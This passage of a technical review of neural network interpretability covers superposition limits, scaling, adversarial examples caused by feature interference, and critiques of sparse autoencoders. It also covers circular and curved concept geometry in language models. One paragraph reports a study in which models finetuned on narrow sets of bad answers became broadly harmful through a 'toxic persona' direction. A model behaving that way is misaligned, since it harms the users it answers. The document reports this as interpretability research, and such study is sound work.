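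Vompa checked a refined version of the formula in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials at each setting. The formula predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. But the simulations also used random directions, which training does not produce. In the network trained on word occurrences, words that occurred together had overlapping directions. A network does not necessarily use the best possible probes either, and *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that a language model's next layer may read features with an imperfect version of them.

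How well a linear readout seems to work also depends on how it is scored. Shi and colleagues show that if features vary independently and by equal amounts, no linear readout can explain more than a fraction m/d of their variance on average. For a million features (d) in 4,096 dimensions (m), that is 0.4%. Yet applying a threshold of 0.5 to the same kind of readout would identify the active features almost perfectly. Both results hold because each feature is so rare that its variance is tiny, and small errors on the inputs where it is absent outweigh that variance. The threshold removes those errors.

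### Computing new features

A network must also combine features, for example by detecting text that is both French and a question. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study this with yes-or-no features. The network receives a set of features and must answer a list of questions of the form "are A and B both present?", with both its inputs and its outputs in superposition. The same architecture must work for any such list, given suitable weights.

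The lower bound comes from counting. With 1,000 input features, there are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 19 bits. A list of 1,000 questions, each about one pair, takes about 19,000 bits, which the weights have to hold. At eight bits per weight, the network needs about 2,400 weights, which is a single square layer of 49 neurons. Just storing the 1,000 answers needs a width on the order of log 1,000.

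A square layer of width m has m² weights, so it can generally compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed. For a width of 4,096, that is about two million, ignoring constant factors. The number of features a layer can store grows much faster, exponentially with its width. The limit on computation holds even if the network may make some errors and only two features are active per input. It doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the neurons are connected.

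Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, computing d′ answers without error using on the order of √d′ log d′ neurons. Inputs pass through overlapping groups of neurons, each serving one output. The construction is practical only when very few features are active, because extending it to k active features multiplies the network's size by a factor on the order of k2ᵏ log d. For 20 active features, k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million.

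Other research suggests that networks could find such solutions. According to Adler and Shavit, a construction by Vaintrob, Mendel, Hänni and Chan needs more neurons, on the order of d′ to the power 2/3 ignoring logarithmic factors, but randomly initialised networks are likely to emulate it. Adler and others later found their own sharing scheme in small networks after ordinary training. This is evidence of how networks might compute in superposition, but it does not show how close they come to the limit. For example, the toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025) performs a similar task with few neurons but has so many parameters that it is far from the bound.

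### Width and the loss of language models

Language models tend to improve steadily with size, and interference may be part of the reason. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with some features occurring more often than others. To control how many features each network represented, they either penalised long feature directions or pushed their lengths towards 1.

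When the networks represented only the most common features, the loss came mostly from the features they left out. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the layer's width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%.

When the networks represented all the features, the loss came from interference between them instead. An active feature causes an error in the reading of another, and the squared error equals the two features' squared overlap. This averages about 1/m in a layer of width m, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues observed this for several different distributions of feature frequency, although the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

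To compare this with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. Its direction was its row in the matrix that turns a model's last activation vector into a score for every token. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss on several collections of text with

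L = C/mᵃ + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that width does not affect, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06. The prediction for pure interference is 1.

This agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't show that interference causes the loss. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the token directions would follow that rule whatever the source of the loss. A bigger problem is that wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in those layers, and suppose that this part shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier theory in which loss falls as 1/m because wider networks average over a larger number of noisy copies of the same computation. Tokens are also a questionable stand-in for features, since they are the model's possible outputs, not the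 concepts it uses to choose among them. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the mechanism has yet to be established. A more direct test would change the amount of superposition in language models of the same width and depth, as Liu and colleagues did in their toy networks.

### Interference as a cause of adversarial examples

Average loss doesn't reveal which combinations of features interfere most, but an attacker can search for them. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) later tested this connection in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

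Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were active. Vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposed pairs. They don't explain the dip, but one possible reason is that a feature in an opposed pair overlaps only with its partner, so an attacker has few small effects to combine. When they also trained networks on attacked inputs alongside ordinary ones, the networks became more robust and represented fewer features per dimension.

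Gorton and Lewis then examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The network's features are unknown, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders rebuilt the activation vectors of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But robust training might make the activation vectors vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild however much the features overlapped.

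In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that received several numbers as evidence for each class and had to choose the class with the most evidence. The input passed through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They predicted that the best attack from one class to another would change each input number in proportion to the overlap between that number's direction in the layer and the difference between the two class directions. Attacks found by a standard search method had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted attacks, compared with about 0 for random changes. When the layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

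The geometry also explained when an attack on one network worked on another. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced all the networks to arrange their classes in the same circular order, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they used the class directions to predict how the scores of the classes not involved would change, then compared these predictions with the actual changes. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version classified 59% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight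 decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 by making the activation vectors vary along fewer directions, which reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the toy results. If the directions for "truck", "car" and "ship" overlap, any change that moves an image from "truck" towards "car" will also alter the score for "ship", even if the image really has become more like a car. The pattern therefore shows that attacks act through overlapping directions, but not that small attacks succeed because of the overlap.

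One rival explanation is that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes add up even without superposition. Another, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on patterns in the data that do predict the label but are easy to disturb. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified ordinary images correctly, which suggests that the alterations contained useful information. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack could activate useful features *through* interference, so both explanations could be partly right. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

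### Which limits apply to trained networks

None of these results shows that a current language model has reached the limits of its width. The quadratic limit applies only to a readout that must work for every combination of k features. As with the triangle of features, training does little to fix a readout that fails only on rare combinations. A network that is wide enough for ordinary test data can therefore still be too narrow to handle inputs chosen to make it fail.

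Neither the typical nor the worst-case guarantee describes unfamiliar combinations, because these are neither random nor chosen to cause errors. In Vompa's example, "Christmas in July", the network has to recognise Christmas without the usual winter context. Vompa also suggests that the limits of linear reading could explain why sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations.

The limit on computation is harder to avoid, because it does not depend on rare inputs or a particular kind of readout. But it assumes that the network might have to compute *any* list of new features, and the lists that matter in practice are probably highly structured. For example, the rule "combine every country with every season" defines hundreds of features. The number of weights therefore limits how many unrelated combinations a network can learn, but the network could learn many more combinations that follow a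 rule.

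## Sparse features extracted from language models

The width limits took a network's features as given, but a language model's features have to be estimated. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs each activation vector from a few entries of a learned dictionary. SAE results are probably the best-known evidence that language models have sparse features. But SAEs are designed to produce sparse descriptions, so the strength of that evidence depends on what they produce from activations that have no sparse structure.

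### How a sparse autoencoder works

An entry in the dictionary is a latent. It may or may not match a feature that the network uses. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the encoder, which gives every latent a score, as

z = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc,

where x is the activation vector, each row of W_enc is a set of reading weights for one latent, and the b terms are learned constants. An activation rule turns these scores into a list a that is mostly zeros. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents:

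x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec gives the direction of one latent and usually has length 1. Apart from the constant, the result has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of features.

The original activation rule is a ReLU. Training then minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the activations and λ sets the price of using them. The top-k rule needs no such penalty, because it keeps only the k highest scores. Two later designs are BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs get more active latents than others, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent.

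Suppose the input is the French question from the first section, (1.6, 0.8), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for French, (0.6, 0.8) for questions and (−0.6, 0.8) for texts that mention a dog. For the first two latents, the encoder uses the probe weights from that section, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). For the third, it uses the weights (−0.6, 0.8) and adds a constant of −0.3. The scores are 1, 1 and −0.62, which the ReLU turns into 1, 1 and 0. The decoder adds (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to get (1.6, 0.8), so the squared error is zero and the penalty is 2λ. A top-k rule with k = 2 gives the same result.

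The same autoencoder fails on the activation vector (−0.6, 0.8), which comes from an English statement about a dog. The scores are −1.2, 1 and 0.7, so the question latent is active even though the text is not a question, and the reconstruction is (0.18, 1.36). Activating only the dog latent, at strength 1, would reconstruct the vector exactly. The encoder does not produce this code because it computes each latent's score with fixed linear weights, which have the limits described in the previous section. Training adjusts the weights and the dictionary to make such errors rare on the training data.

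In this example, the reading weights for French and for questions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the matching dictionary direction. In real autoencoders, reading weights and dictionary directions are less closely aligned. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a median cosine of 0.5 between them.

### Latents that people can interpret and use

Sparse codes made word vectors easier to interpret before anyone applied them to large language models. In one test, people see a few words that score highly on the same dimension and try to find an intruder among them. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which accuracy rose from 57% on the original vectors to 71% on sparse versions. In a 2012 experiment, precision rose from 46% with a standard dense method to 92% with a sparse one.

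In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 latents. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Arabic script. When they held a latent at a high value while the model generated text, the text changed to match what that latent responded to. The same year, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to small models from the Pythia family. They also used latents to locate the information a model uses to choose the right name to complete a sentence.

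Researchers then applied the method to commercial models. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Also in 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the top-k rule to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

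A 2025 result from OpenAI is more useful for testing a prediction. Wang and colleagues studied models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow sets of bad answers. They compared latents before and after this training and found one that they associated with a "toxic persona". Raising it in the original model produced harmful answers, and lowering it in the retrained models reduced them.

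These interventions show that some directions the method finds affect behaviour in a way that fits their descriptions. Whether the method is the best way to find such directions is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, though a later paper disputes this result. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and lowered the priority of its research on the method.

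Steering experiments also do not show that a model's features are sparse. Adding any direction that affects the output will change the model's behaviour, whether the corresponding feature is active on one text in a million or on every text.

### Sparsity supplied by the method

A top-k autoencoder with k = 160 uses at most 160 latents for any input, whatever the data. Because this limit is a setting, the number of active latents isn't evidence about the network. Evidence would have to come from how well so few latents reconstruct the activation vectors, compared with a baseline.

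A sparse code with 0.2% of its latents active can explain about two fifths of pure noise, which contains no features. In a simple example, the data is a vector of 2,304 random numbers, matching the width of Google's Gemma-2-2B model, and the dictionary has 73,728 random directions. The 160 directions closest to the vector have an average squared cosine with it of about 0.0043, roughly ten times the chance level of 1/2,304. The 160 squared cosines add up to s = 0.69. Apart from pointing slightly towards the vector, the chosen directions are almost perpendicular to one another, so a suitable sum of them accounts for about s/(1 + s), or 41%, of the vector's squared length.

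Trained dictionaries do much better than this on real activation vectors. But real vectors vary far more along some directions than others, which makes them easier to reconstruct than noise. A fairer baseline would be noise with the same variances and correlations as the real vectors. If the real vectors needed clearly fewer latents than this noise for the same accuracy, that would be evidence of sparse structure in the layer. That structure could still come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

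### Dictionaries trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much structure appears without learning. They trained top-k autoencoders with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They kept the trained input word vectors in some copies and randomised them in others. In a further control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of a word's vector each time the word appeared.

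Heap and colleagues scored the interpretability of 100 latents per autoencoder. A language model described each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to recognise which marked words in other examples activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

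One explanation is that a random network passes on the sparsity of its input. If x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, then multiplying x by any matrix M gives

Mx = f₁(Mw₁) + f₂(Mw₂) + …,

which has the same features with the same sparsity, along new directions. Text is sparse to begin with. Another explanation is that random networks create sparse-looking structure of their own. In a small experiment, Heap and colleagues compared artificial sparse data with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. The sparse data needed much less activity in the dictionary for a given accuracy. After both had passed through a random two-layer network, most of the difference was gone. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

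In the random networks, a latent usually responded to one word or a few, while latents in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features. But a wide range alone doesn't show that features are abstract, because the range was also wide in the noise control.

Defenders of the method accept the result but dispute how much follows from it. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* points out that the sampled latents from random networks all responded to single words, and attributes part of the effect to the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues themselves say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones in ways that average interpretability scores don't show. They also mention a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found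 much more meaningful structure in the trained networks.

A random network cannot predict text, even text from the training set. If its dictionaries score the same as a trained network's, those scores cannot measure whatever makes the trained network generalise to new text.

### Dictionaries that hardly learn their directions

Another control keeps the trained language model but limits what the autoencoder can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, and only the thresholds and the dictionary were trained.

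The table gives their results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score measures how well a classifier recognises a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the single most useful latent, and chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether, after researchers replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

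| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate the method, not of the method itself.

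Their summary overstates how closely the restricted versions match full training, because it uses the best restricted version for each measure. No single version matches full training on every measure. Across three random starts, two models and several designs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The version kept near its random start is also less restricted than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is about 29 times the typical cosine between random directions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random dictionary has essentially no chance of containing a direction with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but a latent can be useful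 with a much lower cosine. When they raised the minimum cosine with the start from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to the start, variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions completely fixed, the results depended on how they had drawn those directions. Directions that followed the covariance of real activation vectors explained 57% of the variance, as in the table. Uniformly random directions explained 43%, close to the estimate of 41% for pure noise, though this may be a coincidence. The good probing score of the fixed directions is less surprising, because probing depends on the encoder, which was still trained.

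The editing results from the other two layers tested are inconclusive. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One version explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet scored 0.485.

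The strongest part of the result is therefore the editing score on layer 12, where the nearly fixed dictionary matched the fully trained one and both scored well above the baseline of making no edit. But in this test, a mask trained over the whole dictionary selects which latents to swap. With tens of thousands of overlapping latents, the mask could probably produce a useful edit even if no latent matched a feature.

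In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two of its measures failed several checks, and Chanin recommended against using them. The others gave noisier results than researchers had assumed.

The control also matters for claims about angles. Korznikov and colleagues found that early in training, one autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so nearly perpendicular directions in an autoencoder's dictionary are weak evidence that the network's own features are nearly perpendicular.

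### Different seeds, splitting and absorption

If a dictionary lists a network's features, a second dictionary trained on the same data should contain mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents appeared in both dictionaries. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more latents across seeds than those with a top-k rule. Paulo and Belrose regard the dictionaries as useful ways to break up activation vectors rather than as complete lists of the features the model uses.

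Alternatively, if the network has far more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs could each find real but different features. The dictionaries would then be incomplete rather than wrong, and their overlap should grow as they get larger, unless larger dictionaries also divide features more finely.

Agreement between seeds does not guarantee that a feature is interpretable either. The replication of Anthropic's early results found a large group of latents that were almost never active, although 95% of them were active at once on one input. Their encoder weights were nearly the same, and the direction they shared appeared again with different seeds, but attempts to interpret it failed.

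Larger dictionaries often divide a latent into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for French might become separate latents for French questions and French news. Splitting may improve the reconstruction, but the reconstruction doesn't show which level of detail is the network's own. Some splitting is also unavoidable for geometric reasons. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and prove that one ReLU latent can pick it out exactly only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. Isolating a cluster of inputs surrounded by a ring of others therefore takes several latents, each cutting off one side.

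Even a perfect fit of this kind covers only the available examples. Zhang and colleagues note that the region where the latents are active can include large areas with no data, so a latent may respond correctly to every known input but wrongly to new ones.

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, a more troublesome pattern. They found latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter but stayed inactive on certain words starting with that letter. A more specific latent encoded the first-letter information for those words instead.

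The sparsity penalty favours folding a general feature into the latent for a more specific one. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and every text about a dog has both features at strength 1. An accurate code activates both latents, and the penalty is 2λ. If the dog latent instead points halfway between the two directions and takes the value √2, the animal latent can stay inactive on texts about dogs. The reconstruction is equally exact, but the penalty falls to 1.41λ. A top-k rule creates a similar incentive, because the second code leaves room for another active latent.

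The animal latent would then respond to cats, horses and birds but not to dogs. Anyone checking its strongest examples would see only animals and call it an animal detector. The gap would appear only in a search for animals that it misses, and it says nothing about the network, which represented "animal" in every case. (A later section compares dictionaries with ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs.)

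### What the dictionaries leave out

No sparse autoencoder reconstructs a language model's activation vectors exactly. With 160 active latents, the fully trained autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues left 11 to 20% of the variance unexplained, depending on the model and layer. Even small reconstruction errors can greatly worsen the model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, its loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

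The residual could contain rare features that the dictionary has not yet learned, features that are active on most inputs, or concepts that no single direction captures, such as the curved ones in the next section. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the residual, so much of it is systematic, but this does not show what it represents. This leaves a gap in the evidence that language models have sparse features, because the dictionary describes only the part of the vector that a sparse code captures well.

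### When a sparse code can be trusted

Klindt and colleagues argue that, under some conditions, the true features are the only possible solution. Suppose hidden variables, such as the objects in a picture, generate the data, and a classifier learns its task perfectly. If all the variables matter for the task and the classifier loses none of them, its activation vectors must be a linear function of the variables. If the variables are also sparse enough, compressed sensing allows a sparse code to recover them exactly, except for their order.

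The first step assumes an ideally trained network, and the proofs concern classifiers that recognise objects, so applying them to language models requires further argument. The second step assumes the sparsity one would like to demonstrate. Korznikov and colleagues point out that finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in general, so training might miss the right answer even where only one exists.

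Artificial vectors with known features offer a way to check this. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the plain top-k design found 99.9% of them, while the other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a success.

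When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four dictionaries explained 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. These percentages count rare and common features equally, but with the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times any feature is active. The dictionaries therefore missed most of the features, but a smaller share of the features active in a typical vector.

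This test is hard because, by the formula k log(d/k) in the previous section, even sparse optimisation needs a width on the order of 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 100, before counting constant factors. That is all the available width. Top-k's near-perfect result shows that the directions can still be learned when they are equally common. But top-k did not keep its lead on real activation vectors, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained version.

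SynthSAEBench, which has correlated and hierarchical features, is easier in this respect, because the same formula gives about 210 dimensions for its features and it has 768. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored how well each latent detected its closest feature using F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best design was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct each vector from the first part of its dictionary alone, as well as from larger parts. It scored about 0.88, even though its reconstructions were worse than those of other designs. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features.

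The information was therefore available to a linear readout, but the autoencoders did not find all of it. Failures on language models do not necessarily mean that the linear representation hypothesis is wrong. The autoencoders may have missed information partly because of their size, since the recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately because, they argue, dictionaries for language models are also too small. A small dictionary gains accuracy by mixing features that tend to occur together into one latent.

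The Matching Pursuit autoencoder rebuilt SynthSAEBench's vectors most accurately, but without learning the right features. It chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the vector before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the vectors' width so that features overlapped more, it explained more of the variance but detected the features less well, because it was using accidental overlaps to fit the vectors. Stronger correlations between features also raised the variance explained by the autoencoders while slightly lowering their detection scores.

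A convincing case for sparse features in a real language model would need several kinds of evidence. Reconstructing the model's activation vectors should take fewer active latents than reconstructing noise with the same covariance, or activations from the same network with random weights. The latents should reappear with other seeds and dictionary sizes. Changing a latent should have the predicted effect on inputs unlike those used to describe it, including inputs that combine it with features it rarely occurs with. This last test would also connect the dictionary to generalisation, which reconstruction and interpretability scores do not.

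## Concepts that form circles, curves and hierarchies

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has a single direction. This suits a property that a text either has or lacks, such as being in French. It is less suited to the days of the week, which come in a repeating order, or to the number of characters in a line, which can take many values. If a network represents such a concept in a plane or along a curve, no single latent can capture it.

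### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for concepts of this kind. They reasoned that an autoencoder would cover a plane with many overlapping directions, so they grouped the dictionary directions for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results along their main axes of variation. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each appeared in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The main axis usually measured how strongly the concept was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

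Two ordinary features also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for a feature that cannot be split. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as breeds of dog might be. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 cannot be divided in either way. If one coordinate is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle does not change this.

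Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so the test gives two scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate carries about the other under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. GPT-2's circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on the two scores combined. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features.

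They then tested whether the models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral correctly answered 31 and 125. They next moved the vector for one day to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. They calculated the new position from the formula for a circle, without using any vector recorded for the other day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

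At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found through the autoencoder worked slightly less well than one fitted directly to the questions. But it still worked at layer 6, where the fitted plane had almost no effect.

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it correctly answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions, about what guessing would achieve (7 and 12). So a network can have an orderly representation without being able to calculate with it. The interventions also don't show how the larger models calculate. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites evidence from Feucht and others that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

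### Counting characters along a curve

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word will not fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In the model Gurnee and colleagues studied, the average vectors for the number of characters so far in a line, from 1 to 150, form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe on an early layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the count has a single direction. When the researchers replaced the part of a vector in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line. Removing these dimensions hurt its predictions mainly where a line break came next.

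A curve can store 150 counts better than a straight line, because it can keep neighbouring counts further apart with vectors of similar length. On a line, the vectors would have to become very long, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. The model also rescales its vectors to a standard length, after which the points on a line span at most 180°, or about 1.2° per count.

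Packing a curve into a few dimensions produces a particular pattern of angles. Suppose the points on a circle should resemble only their close neighbours, but the layer has just five dimensions for them. The best approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest waves around the circle. If these have equal weight, two points separated by an angle φ have a cosine of

(1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ)/5.

The cosine similarity between the vectors for two points on the circle falls from 1 at 0° to 0 at 72° and −0.25 near 105°, then rises to 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues found that similarity rises and falls in a similar way among the vectors for different counts, so the directions for values of one quantity can be far from orthogonal.

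The curve also makes it easier to compare the current count with the line width. An attention head, a component that compares positions in the text, rotates the count's curve to line up with a separate curve for the line width. This raises the cosine between matching points from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1. The head adds a small offset, so it responds when the count is slightly below the limit. A linear map can rotate a curve this way, but it can only stretch or shift a line. The same rotation works for every line width, so the model does not need a separate rule for each.

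The model later compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and one flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. On real text, the boundary gave an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Orthogonality is convenient here but not necessary. If the two quantities varied along straight lines, any two directions that were not parallel would allow a flat boundary, as in the French example.

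### Categories and levels of a hierarchy

Some concepts, such as "animal", have no order and no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore gave such concepts a vector with a length as well as a direction. They estimated these vectors from the ones the Gemma model uses to score possible next tokens, for 957 concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

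A concept with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, then becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Park and colleagues explain that its corners are the vectors for the values and that it contains all mixtures of them. The simplest case is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

In a hierarchy, the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" should be orthogonal to the *step* from it to a narrower concept such as "mammal", not to the vector for "mammal" itself. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is then (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to "animal", although "animal" and "mammal" have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Switching from "mammal" to "bird" leaves the component along "animal" at 1.

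All of this depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues use what they call a causal inner product, defined as one under which concepts that can vary freely of each other are perpendicular. For such concepts, orthogonality is thus partly a matter of definition. Their concrete choice is whitening,

g = Σ^(−1/2)(γ − μ),

where γ is a token's vector and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for all tokens. After this step, the tokens vary equally in every direction, and Park and colleagues take ordinary inner products between the results.

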